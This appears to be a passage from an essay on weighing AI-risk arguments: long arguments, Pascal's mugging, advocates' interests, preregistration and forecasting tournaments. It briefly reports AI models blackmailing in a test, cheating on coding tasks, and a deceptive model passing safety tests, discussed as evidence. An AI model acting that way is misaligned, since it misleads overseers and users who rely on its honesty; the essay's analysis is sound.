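Ordinary outreach for a cause also uses workshops, retreats and friendly hosts. University clubs and courses about the risks of AI multiplied in 2022 and 2023, and people in the field began to worry about how they persuaded students. Some organisers knew little about machine learning and had joined because they thought the cause was important. They had more reason to recruit people than to check the arguments. A student might hear that many researchers fear a catastrophe without hearing how widely their estimates vary. In a reading group, students could skim the texts, feel that concern was the correct response, and leave believing a conclusion they couldn't explain.

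This is one-sided teaching, and calling it a cult makes it harder to fix. A student who loses interest in a weekly reading group can stop going, and will lose a free dinner and perhaps some friends. The group does not decide where students live or whom they date. Critics within the field have suggested modest changes, such as reading the texts during the meeting, asking participants to argue both sides, inviting disagreement and not trying to persuade anyone. Organisers could also check whether the objections they teach come from actual sceptics. A course that presents only weak objections, each with a rebuttal, makes students less receptive to the people they most need to hear from. A course for optimists could do the same by presenting and rebutting only weak arguments for doom.

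Outreach comes closer to high control as it takes over more of a person's life. A weekend retreat is easy to leave. A residential fellowship may provide a salary, a room, a visa and nearly all of someone's friends, and a fellow who changes their mind about AI risk could lose several of these at once, even if everyone involved is kind and nobody planned it. Brennan advises people to keep work, housing and therapy separate, and to have several friends outside the community. Organisers can reduce this risk by promising to pay fellows to the end of their term whatever they conclude, and by helping those who leave find other work.

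## How much should an argument's length, stakes and source count against it?

A fellow on an AI safety programme will eventually hear an argument that they can't refute but don't quite believe. People often discount such an argument because it has too many steps, relies on enormous stakes, or comes from someone who gains if others accept it. Each of these reasons justifies some doubt, but often less than people think, and each applies to reassuring arguments as well as frightening ones.

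### Long arguments

Suppose an argument has six steps, each with an 80% chance of being right, and needs all of them. If the steps are independent, the chance that all six are right is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.26

An argument can therefore look solid at every step and still probably contain a mistake. This is one reason to share the suspicion of Barnett and colleagues, the founders of the start-up Mechanize, who complain that the case for AI doom rests on "long chains of abstract reasoning".

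Eliezer Yudkowsky, the main target of that complaint, thinks people often misuse this arithmetic. His example, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and concluded that his overall chance was about 2%. By the following March, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but the probability on prediction markets was 74%.

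Yudkowsky objects to the method behind the 2% forecast, though he grants that a low estimate was reasonable in 2015 and one unlikely event doesn't discredit it. Each probability in the product should be conditional, meaning the chance of that step if all the earlier ones have happened. A candidate who has won the first four stages is probably stronger than anyone thought, so his chance at the fifth is no longer 50%. Even people who know this rule find it hard to imagine how much a string of surprises would change their minds. If the first of the six steps has an 80% chance, the second 90% once the first has happened, and the other four 95% each, the total is 59%, compared with 26% if every step is given 80%.

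A paediatrician made the same mistake at Sally Clark's murder trial in Britain. According to Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy*, the paediatrician took the chance of one cot death in the Clark family, 1 in 8,500, and squared it to get 1 in 73 million for two. But cot deaths tend to run in families, perhaps because of shared genes or surroundings. If one death had raised the chance of another to 1 in 100 (an invented figure), the chance of both would have been 1 in 850,000. Clark spent more than three years in prison before a court overturned her conviction for killing her sons.

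Dependence between steps can also make a conclusion less likely. Suppose a story of AI catastrophe requires early systems to misbehave and people to carry on regardless. Worse misbehaviour makes people more likely to stop, so the second step becomes less probable once the first has happened.

Yudkowsky next points out that there may be more than one way to reach the conclusion. If a second, independent six-step route also has a 26% chance, the chance that at least one works is about 46%. Silver's last stage was a fight at the party convention. *Multiple stage fallacy*, Arbital's encyclopedia entry on Yudkowsky's idea, notes that Trump won enough delegates to avoid one.

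People also prefer moderate probabilities, because 99% sounds overconfident. If a plan has twenty steps and each is 99% likely to succeed, the plan has an 82% chance of working. Someone who cautiously gives each step 90% gets 12%. A sceptic who wants a low number can get one by listing more steps, and a pessimist can lower the estimate of humanity's chance of survival in the same way. Nate Soares's list of things that must go right may be an example.

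Yudkowsky says he has never reasoned in stages and recommends that nobody else do so, which goes too far. His most scornful example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman answered in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), and several readers thought Yudkowsky had never shown where the estimate went wrong. One reader tried to find the error, arguing that if Kaufman's early steps all went well, the most likely explanation would be that cryonics had become large and successful, which would make the later steps more likely too. Another, who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that the top forecasters used staged estimates all the time.

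Breaking an argument into steps is a good way to find the step that causes the disagreement. Multiplying the steps' probabilities gives a misleading result, however, when someone leaves out other routes to the conclusion or treats related steps as independent. Pessimists and sceptics about AI tend to differ in how far they trust long arguments, but the multiplication itself favours neither side.

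### The chance that the argument is wrong

A 26% chance that all six steps are right doesn't mean a 26% chance that the conclusion is true, since bad arguments often have true conclusions. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out a formula that keeps these two things apart. If X is the event and A means that the argument about it is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

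P(X | A) is the probability of the event if the argument is sound, and P(X | not A) is its probability if the argument is flawed.

Suppose an argument would make a catastrophe 90% likely if it were sound. A reader can't find a mistake in it, but gives it only a 20% chance of being sound. If it is flawed, the reader would put the risk at 2%. Then:

P(X) = 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.18 + 0.016 = 0.196

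Suppose a reader gives an argument a 20% chance of being sound, and would put the probability of its conclusion at 90% if it is sound and 2% if it isn't. The reader's overall probability should then be 19.6%, which is far below 90% but nearly ten times 2%. Someone who says "I don't buy it" and goes back to 2% has treated the 20% chance of soundness as zero.

The result also depends on what else the reader believes. If other reasons would lead the reader to put the risk at 30% even without this argument, the total is 42%. Refuting one argument for AI doom therefore does little to reassure someone who has several others, and it would be unfair to accuse them of ignoring the refutation.

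Ord and colleagues devised the formula for reassuring arguments. Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, and there is only a one in 1,000 chance that the report has a serious flaw. If it does, the chance of disaster is one in 1,000. Multiplying the two one in 1,000 chances gives one in a million, so the risk is about a thousand times the report's estimate, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

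This applies to reassuring forecasts about AI too. Suppose a sceptic argues that the risk of extinction is 0.1%. If the argument has an 80% chance of being sound, and the risk would be 10% if it were flawed, the total risk is 0.08% + 2%, or about 2.1%, which is about twenty times the sceptic's figure. The formula moves extreme estimates towards the middle because, when an estimate is close to 0% or 100%, correcting nearly any mistake in it would move it in that direction.

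Serious flaws are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff give the wrong dose about 1–2% of the time, even though a mistake can kill. In 1954, American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo bomb test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

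Long arguments are also more likely to contain a mistake. Before physicists switched on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York, an analysis put the chance that it would turn the Earth into an exotic form of matter at less than 2 in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the analysis had about a 0.3% chance of containing one, more than a million times the risk it estimated.

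The analysis did have a gap, but a flaw in a safety argument doesn't show that there is any danger. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because a planet destroyed by such a disaster would have no observers left. When they corrected for this, they concluded that the risk was still below one in a trillion per year.

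Physicists have offered much smaller numbers than these. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist, spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black hole disaster. If the physics is right, a chance that small makes the disaster practically impossible. But the figure leaves out the chance that the physics is wrong, which accounts for most of any remaining risk.

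Adding independent arguments helps more than making one argument more precise. Mangano and Steven Giddings gave three reasons not to fear black holes at the collider: they should evaporate, if they didn't evaporate they probably couldn't lose their electric charge, and any that could swallow the Earth quickly would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see. If each argument had a 1% chance of being flawed, and the flaws were unrelated, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. If an AI company relies on three safety tests that a deceptive model could pass in the same way, it has something closer to one argument.

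The formula's weakness is that people have to guess the numbers. Ord and colleagues note that safety advocates and protesters can both build their hopes into a model, and here they can do so through their choice of P(A). A reader who gives every argument for doom a 5% chance of being sound, and every argument for safety 95%, has only restated an opinion. But the reader has at least had to state it, and can then ask whether they would have given the same argument 5% if it had led to the opposite conclusion.

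### Pascal's mugging

If even small probabilities of disaster deserve attention, someone can make any demand seem reasonable by claiming that enough is at stake. Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in a 2007 post, and Bostrom turned it into a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging* (2009).

A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. In return, the mugger promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal thinks the chance that the mugger has such powers and will keep any promise he makes is one in 10 quadrillion. Multiplying the promised days by that chance gives an expected gain of 100 happy days, in exchange for the one he would lose. Pascal can't find a mistake in the math, so he hands over the wallet.

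Pascal might have done better to lower the probability as the promise grew. He does this earlier in the dialogue, when the mugger offers him 20,000 livres and Pascal doubts that he has so much money. But once the mugger claims to have magic powers, the promise can grow faster than a person's doubts. In a notation Yudkowsky uses, 3^^3 is over 7 trillion, and 3^^^3 is too large to write out. Promising the larger number makes the claim only slightly more complicated, so it is hard to justify making it that much less probable.

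Philosophers haven't found an answer without drawbacks. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to replace it with a ticket for ten years that has a 99.9% chance of working. Each later offer has ten times as many years and is 0.1% less likely to work than the one before. Every trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

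Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value gambles with tiny chances of vast payoffs has one of three strange implications. It can recommend giving up a sure good for a tiny chance of a vast one. It can permit someone to turn down an unlimited gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. Or it can allow A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Refusing Pascal's mugger is surely right, but nobody has a general theory that explains why without absurd results elsewhere.

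One proposed explanation is that other unlikely possibilities offset the mugger's promise. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, call this the "many muggers" response, after the old objection to Pascal's Wager that there are many possible gods to bet on. Ord and colleagues respond similarly to the worry that their formula would forbid everything. Dropping a pencil might somehow destroy the world, but if there is no plausible mechanism, not dropping it might do so too.

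People often call concern about AI extinction a Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the objection doesn't fit, because the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. *Most\* small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that people routinely guard against much smaller risks, such as one-in-a-million dangers in aviation.

This reply is right about whether the danger deserves attention, but a person deciding what to do needs to know the chance that their own action changes the outcome. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10%, and a year of someone's work would lower it by one in a billion. With 8 billion people alive, that work would save eight lives on average, which makes it worthwhile without any philosophical trick. The figure reaches trillions only if the person counts everyone who might live in the future, and then the case starts to look more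 like the mugger's. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* moves the scene to a present-day pub, where a stranger asks for a free pint and supports the request with realistic claims about how everyday acts could affect humanity's future.

The action might also make things worse. Safety research can speed up AI by making it more useful, and a campaign to slow one country's AI development could help a more reckless country. When the chance of averting a catastrophe and the chance of causing it are both around one in a billion, the case for acting depends on the difference between them, which nobody can measure.

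So large stakes are a good reason to spend time checking an argument, but they don't make it any more likely to be sound.

### Refusing to be convinced

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), on the blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around collisions and near-misses between planets. Velikovsky seemed obviously correct to him, but so did the rebuttals, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, whose cases also seemed unanswerable but contradicted one another. At least some of the cases that had convinced him had to be wrong, so he decided that he was gullible about ancient history and should believe the professors.

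Alexander uses the term "epistemic learned helplessness" for admitting that an argument makes sense and refusing to change one's mind anyway. If false arguments in a field sound as convincing to someone as true ones, then how convincing an argument sounds gives that person no evidence about whether it is true (a likelihood ratio of 1). Alexander follows this policy only in fields where he knows little and misleading arguments are common, but he thinks most people should use it more widely, because otherwise any clever salesman or politician could talk them into anything.

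This is sensible advice for a reader who can't judge the technical arguments about AI, though it is harder to follow than in Alexander's example. Historians agree that Velikovsky was wrong, but AI researchers disagree about the risk of extinction, so a reader who defers to them is left with a wide range of estimates, none close to certainty either way.

Alexander also thinks the policy protects people from doing terrible things. He suggests that some well-educated terrorists had never had reason to distrust a good argument, so when they met one for terrorism, they acted on it. This is speculation, but arithmetic supports a rule against committing serious harm however good the argument for it seems. Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 arguments for violence or fraud are right, and that a fairly astute person finds 90% of the right ones convincing and only 10% of the wrong ones. That person will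 be convinced by 9 right arguments and 999 wrong ones, so when they feel sure an exception is justified, they will be mistaken more than 99% of the time.

A law student commenting on the essay gave the example of *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 case in which the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilisation. The student had found that nearly everyone involved had very good legal and scientific arguments. The only dissenter was Pierce Butler, an unfashionable conservative Catholic. He wrote no opinion, so nobody knows whether he had a better argument or simply refused to be persuaded.

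Alexander concedes that people who reject strange arguments will also reject true warnings, and says that only people who never learn such caution can discover that something basic is wrong. *Big Bang, Low Bar* compares warnings about AI with the one that Roger Boisjoly and fellow engineers gave before the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The engineers had no large trials to cite, only expert judgement that the cold made the launch unsafe. NASA went ahead, and seven astronauts died.

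But a rule against harmful acts would not have stopped NASA from listening to Boisjoly, because he was asking for a delay, which would have been expensive and embarrassing. The rule rules out much less than a general refusal to be convinced does. Someone who follows it can still take a warning seriously, investigate it, publish it, lobby about it or resign over it, as long as they don't hurt or defraud anyone because of it.

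For AI, the rule settles the easy cases. It forbids an activist from attacking a data centre to save humanity, and an executive from lying to regulators to bring forward a cure for cancer. It doesn't settle whether to build advanced AI or pause it, because optimists think a pause would leave people to die waiting for new medicines, while pessimists think building it could kill everyone. As *Big Bang, Low Bar* observes, doing nothing is one of the options in that case, and people have to choose using whatever rough probabilities they have.

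### Advocates and filtered evidence

The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Daydreams are an unreliable source of ideas about chemistry, but benzene does have a ring. Rejecting Kekulé's idea because it came from a daydream would be the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim by its origin when the origin has no bearing on whether it is true.

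An argument's source does matter when a reader relies on the speaker for facts, as with the trusted and distrusted sources discussed earlier, or for the choice of which facts to mention. Evidence is filtered when someone has selected it to support a conclusion. Even if every item is accurate, the reader can go wrong by treating the selection as a fair sample.

Suppose a skilled advocate can make a persuasive case 90% of the time when they are right and 60% of the time when they are wrong. The likelihood ratio of a persuasive case is then 90/60, or 1.5. A reader who gave the advocate's conclusion a 50% chance of being true should move to 60%, and one who gave it 20% should move to about 27%. If the advocate could always make a persuasive case, the ratio would be 1 and the reader shouldn't move.

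An advocate's failure is more informative. This advocate fails to find a persuasive case 10% of the time when right and 40% of the time when wrong, so a weak case has a ratio of 10/40, or 0.25, and should lower a reader's confidence from 50% to 20%. Hearing an equally skilled opponent helps for the same reason. If both cases are persuasive, they cancel out. If the first is persuasive and the opponent's is weak, the combined ratio is 1.5 × 4 = 6, which raises the reader's confidence from 50% to about 86%.

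These ratios apply to a reader who can tell only that an argument sounds good. A reader who can check the argument itself should rely on what they find. For example, a computer-checked proof is no less valid because someone was paid to produce it.

Nearly everyone who argues about AI has an interest in the answer, and often has interests on both sides:

| Who | Reasons to overstate the danger | Reasons to understate it |
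|---|---|---|
| Safety organisations and their staff | Donations, attention, years of public warnings | Better-paid jobs at AI companies, funders who hold AI shares |
| AI companies and their staff | Danger makes the product sound powerful | Revenue, shares, the wish to keep building |
| Critics of the doom case | Few | Start-ups of their own, a reputation for level-headedness |

Researchers also have an interest in continuing work they enjoy. Many safety researchers trained in machine learning and like it, and they often conclude that machine-learning research is the best way to make AI safe. A pause would put some of them out of work.

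The debate over *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* shows how quickly financial interests can take over a discussion. When Vasco Grilo reposted the essay by Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2026, one reader called its arguments reasonable but couldn't read them in good faith, because the authors run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all valuable work. Another answered that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and that they would probably lose this income if they announced that the risk was low. Others replied that such salaries are ordinary in AI, whereas Barnett could become a billionaire if Mechanize succeeds.

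Barnett replied that he had been publicly sceptical of AI risk since at least 2023, before he had any plan to start a company. Yudkowsky replied that a donor had given him cryptocurrency partly so that he would feel free to change his mind, and that he had already changed the institute's mission twice. These are good reasons to doubt that money produced either man's opinion, but they don't rule out other motives. Each has years of public statements to stay consistent with, and Barnett thought that friends and colleagues influence people's views far more than money does. Meanwhile, a participant who admired the essay complained that only one comment had dealt with its substance.

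The two sides had also questioned each other's motives in print. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares call one of their conclusions a "bitter pill" that people find hard to swallow. *Is there not legitimate disagreement about this premise of IABI,ED?* (enfascination, 2025) objected that this treats disagreement as emotional avoidance. Another LessWrong user replied that authors may point out a bias if they then give detailed arguments, as Yudkowsky and Soares did. Barnett and colleagues describe the book's method as closer to theology than science, though they say it would be unfair to dismiss Yudkowsky and Soares as religious leaders.

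A fair reader could give each side's persuasive writing the same ratio of 1.5, so that the two cancel out and leave the parts the reader can check. For example, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of bad behaviour by AI models, including blackmail in a test and cheating on coding tasks, as evidence that AI develops alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail and cheating are thoroughly human. They seem right that the list doesn't favour alien drives over human ones, but a powerful system with human vices could also be dangerous.

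Their main objection is that the theory of doom makes no predictions that anyone can test before the disaster. They compare distrust of friendly chatbots to suspecting that a colleague's home-made cookies are poisoned. We can dismiss the suspicion about cookies because we have long experience of colleagues and very few are poisoners, but we have no such experience of AI powerful enough to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a model trained to seem friendly to seem friendly whatever its aims, while optimists expect it to seem friendly because it is. Friendly behaviour is about equally probable on both views, so it gives us little reason to prefer either. The optimists' forecast about superintelligence is also no easier to test than the pessimists'.

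Ord and colleagues suggest getting round this problem, for catastrophes in general, by testing what a theory predicts about smaller and more common failures. Both sides could do that by writing down what they expect from next year's models, including how often the models will deceive users or get around restrictions, and what result would count against their own view.

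## Does recording one's views in advance improve judgement?

If optimists and pessimists about AI wrote down what they expect from next year's models, they would find out afterwards who had been wrong. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether writing down their expectations would also make their later beliefs more accurate.

"Preregistration" can mean recording a study's hypothesis and planned analysis before seeing the data, or recording a belief, with a date and preferably a probability, before the events that will test it. Most of the evidence is about studies, but it also suggests how records of beliefs are likely to fail.

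### What registration did for studies

Suppose a medical trial measures 20 unrelated outcomes, and the treatment affects none of them. Each outcome has a 5% chance of looking statistically significant by luck. The chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

A researcher who reports only the outcome that showed an effect will therefore declare a useless treatment effective about two times in three. If the researcher must name one outcome beforehand, the chance falls to 5%.

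In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large American trials of ways to treat or prevent heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a benefit. Around 2000, researchers had to start publicly registering their main outcome. Of the 25 later trials, only 2 (8%) found a benefit. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because a new drug has less room to improve on modern care.

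Psychologists have gone further with registered reports. A journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect any data, and agrees to publish the study whatever the results. In 2021, Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Many of the registered reports were attempts to replicate doubtful findings, but the figure was only 50% for the rest. Researchers may also choose this format for riskier ideas. Still, psychologists who use the ordinary format probably aren't right 96% of the time.

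Preregistration has less effect when no journal has promised to publish the results. Olmo van den Akker and colleagues (2024) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that weren't preregistered. The preregistered studies had larger samples, but just as many positive results. Abel Brodeur and colleagues collected 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in economics. Registering a trial made no meaningful difference to the signs of selective reporting, but registering it with a complete analysis plan reduced them.

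Researchers don't always follow even a detailed plan. Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their registered plans. On average, each paper correctly reported 76% of the main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added about five outcomes without disclosing that they were new. The team wrote correction letters about 58 of the trials, and the journals published 23 of them.

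Advocates of preregistration have also failed to follow it. In 2023, John Protzko and colleagues reported that four laboratories had discovered 16 new effects using preregistration, large samples and open materials, and that 86% of attempts to replicate them succeeded, which seemed to be strong evidence that careful methods produce reliable psychology. Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer later pointed out that the team had not preregistered the paper's central analysis, despite claiming to have done so. The team had originally planned to study whether effects fade when researchers repeat an experiment.

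The journal retracted the paper in September 2024 because its editors were concerned that the team had chosen measures and analyses after seeing the data. The team admitted the false statement about preregistration but disputed the other criticisms. The study couldn't have shown that preregistration works, because it had no comparison group of laboratories using ordinary methods. The retraction doesn't show that preregistration fails, and critics could find the problem only because they had dated plans to compare with the paper.

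### Remembering what you thought

People who know how something turned out tend to think they had expected it. Shortly before President Nixon visited Beijing and Moscow in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked Israeli students how likely various events were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. They later asked the students to recall their answers. Most overestimated the probabilities they had given to the events they believed had happened.

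Hindsight bias leads people to remember their predictions as closer to the outcome than they were. In 2004, Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues pooled 95 studies of it and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations, which is modest but large enough to matter for someone reviewing their own record. A researcher who gave an AI breakthrough a 10% chance and, after it happens, remembers saying 30% will think their understanding of the field needs less correction than it does.

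Recording a dated probability prevents forecasters from forgetting a miss, though they might still explain it away. The forecast needs resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether the event happened. Almost any outcome could be said to fit "AI will be doing serious mathematics soon", but "a 10% chance that an AI system wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025" can be checked against what happened.

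None of this shows that keeping a record makes a person's next belief more accurate. To test that, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to write down probabilities before reading the evidence and others to read it without writing anything, then score both groups on later events. Trials of forecasting training don't answer the question, because everyone in them records forecasts. In 2019, Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Hal Arkes reported that taking part in forecasting tournaments made people's political attitudes more moderate. This is encouraging, but moderate attitudes aren't necessarily accurate.

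Writing a view down may also make it harder to give up. In Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard's 1955 version of Asch's line-judging experiments, people who had written down their own judgement first were less likely to go along with the group. This helped them because the group was wrong, but it would have hurt them if the group had been right. A researcher who posts a probability of doom under their own name also has a reputation to protect, so a private record, or one that sets dates for revising the number, is probably safer than a public declaration.

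### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best record of views about AI risk comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. Its 169 participants included specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, as well as superforecasters, who are generalists selected for their accuracy in earlier tournaments. They answered 172 questions and could earn rewards for accurate forecasts and for arguments that persuaded others.

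By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes the results, of which the most surprising was about the Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for gifted school pupils. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Their Brier scores on the question are:

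superforecasters: (1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.955

experts: (1 − 0.086)² ≈ 0.835

Both scores are close to 1, the worst possible. The experts gave the event 3.7 times the probability that the other group did, so the result counts in their favour, but an expert who feels vindicated should remember that they gave it less than one chance in ten. After three more years of progress, the result seems almost inevitable, and without the 2022 figures many participants would probably remember half expecting it.

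Both groups also underestimated language models on three benchmarks, or standard tests. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of exam questions from many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages. The Brier scores here treat each forecast as a simple yes or no:

| Result | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' Brier score | Superforecasters' Brier score |
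|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 0.835 | 0.955 |
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 0.618 | 0.823 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 0.563 | 0.861 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 0.319 | 0.638 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 0.584 | 0.819 |

Someone who answered 50% to all four questions would have scored 0.25. The four failures aren't independent, because language models improved faster than almost anyone expected, and a person who missed that would have got all four questions wrong. For the same reason, the experts' lead is weaker evidence than four independent wins would be.

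The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. A reader who saw only one of these sets of results might conclude that superforecasters don't understand technology, or that experts oversell their fields.

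Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

However, individual participants did not beat the simple methods of predicting no change or extending the current trend. These methods had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the prediction of no change, and no sign that it beat the trend. Anyone forecasting AI could start by extending the trend, then write down any reasons they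 have to expect something else.

### Does a good record say who is right about doom?

The tournament's organisers hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run estimates to trust. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. Months of argument hardly moved either side. The institute later ran a smaller project in which sceptics and worried forecasters looked for the reasons they disagreed.

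The Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically significant correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the various long-run risks. All the correlations were close to zero, so neither people who are worried about these risks nor people who aren't can cite the results to claim that better forecasters agree with them.

There could still be a link too weak for this tournament to detect. Accuracy on 38 questions, several of which rose and fell together, is a noisy measure of skill, and noise shrinks a correlation. Suppose the true correlation between skill and a belief about risk is 0.3, and only 30% of the variation in people's scores reflects skill. The correlation that researchers would expect to see is:

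0.3 × √0.3 ≈ 0.16

With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to count as statistically significant, so they could easily miss this one.

Success at predicting AI test scores is weak evidence that someone can predict whether AI will cause extinction. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, adds that the most reputable AI forecasters have a worse record outside technology. For example, Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* correctly predicted chatbots, models that write notes to themselves while reasoning, and AI agents, but most of its predictions about politics and culture failed. Nardo thinks politics and culture will increasingly determine how AI turns out.

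### Newer surveys

Forecasters have since predicted benchmark results more accurately. The research group Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted how AI would progress during 2025. Most had heard about the survey through AI Digest, a newsletter and website. The respondents were the kind of people critics accuse of hype. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as extinction.

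| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast was nearly exact on two benchmarks, too low on two others, and too high on software repairs. This is much more accurate than the 2022 forecasts, but the forecasters were looking one year ahead instead of about three, and had already seen language models improve rapidly. Some also answered carelessly, predicting RE-Bench scores above the theoretical maximum of about 1.8.

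The forecasters were less accurate about the effects of AI progress. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, though Epoch AI calculated that most forecasts would have been too low even with the correct one. But they overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem when only about 0.6% did. Someone who believes in fast progress could therefore cite the revenue, and someone who thinks such believers are out of touch with the public could cite the poll.

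Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. OpenAI raised its ratings for cybersecurity (median forecast 60%), biological and similar weapons (30%) and autonomy (65%). The median forecasts had Brier scores of 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12, an average of about 0.26, which is no better than answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge the forecasters, but their answers gave no sign of special insight into the models' dangers.

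People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected them later. This resembles the tournament's result, and Epoch AI gives a good explanation. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil of Mechanize disagree less about how fast benchmark scores will rise than about how much those scores mean. Both could predict the scores perfectly and still disagree by decades about when AI will replace human workers.

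The Forecasting Research Institute now asks a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for new predictions every month or so, partly to see how their views change. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely importance in 2040 twice, nine months apart. On a scale up to 10, with credit cards at 7 and electricity at 8, the average expert's rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the average superforecaster's from 7.50 to 7.89.

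The superforecasters, who had underestimated AI most in 2022, moved further. That looks like learning, but everyone on the panel keeps a record, so we can't tell whether the records caused it. Among individuals, 15% moved up by more than a point and 11% moved down by as much. The panel may still be too cautious. Between 20 April and 11 May, its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, the evaluation group METR reported a model that could already do tasks of 3.1 hours.

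### Forecasts that depend on the pace of progress

The panel's newest estimates of disaster are more useful than a single p(doom) because they depend on how fast AI improves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert puts the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 5% if it is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best people at mental and physical work. The estimate is 2% when no rate of progress is assumed, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

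Suppose that one person held all these views and thought progress must be either slow or rapid. If p is their probability of rapid progress, then:

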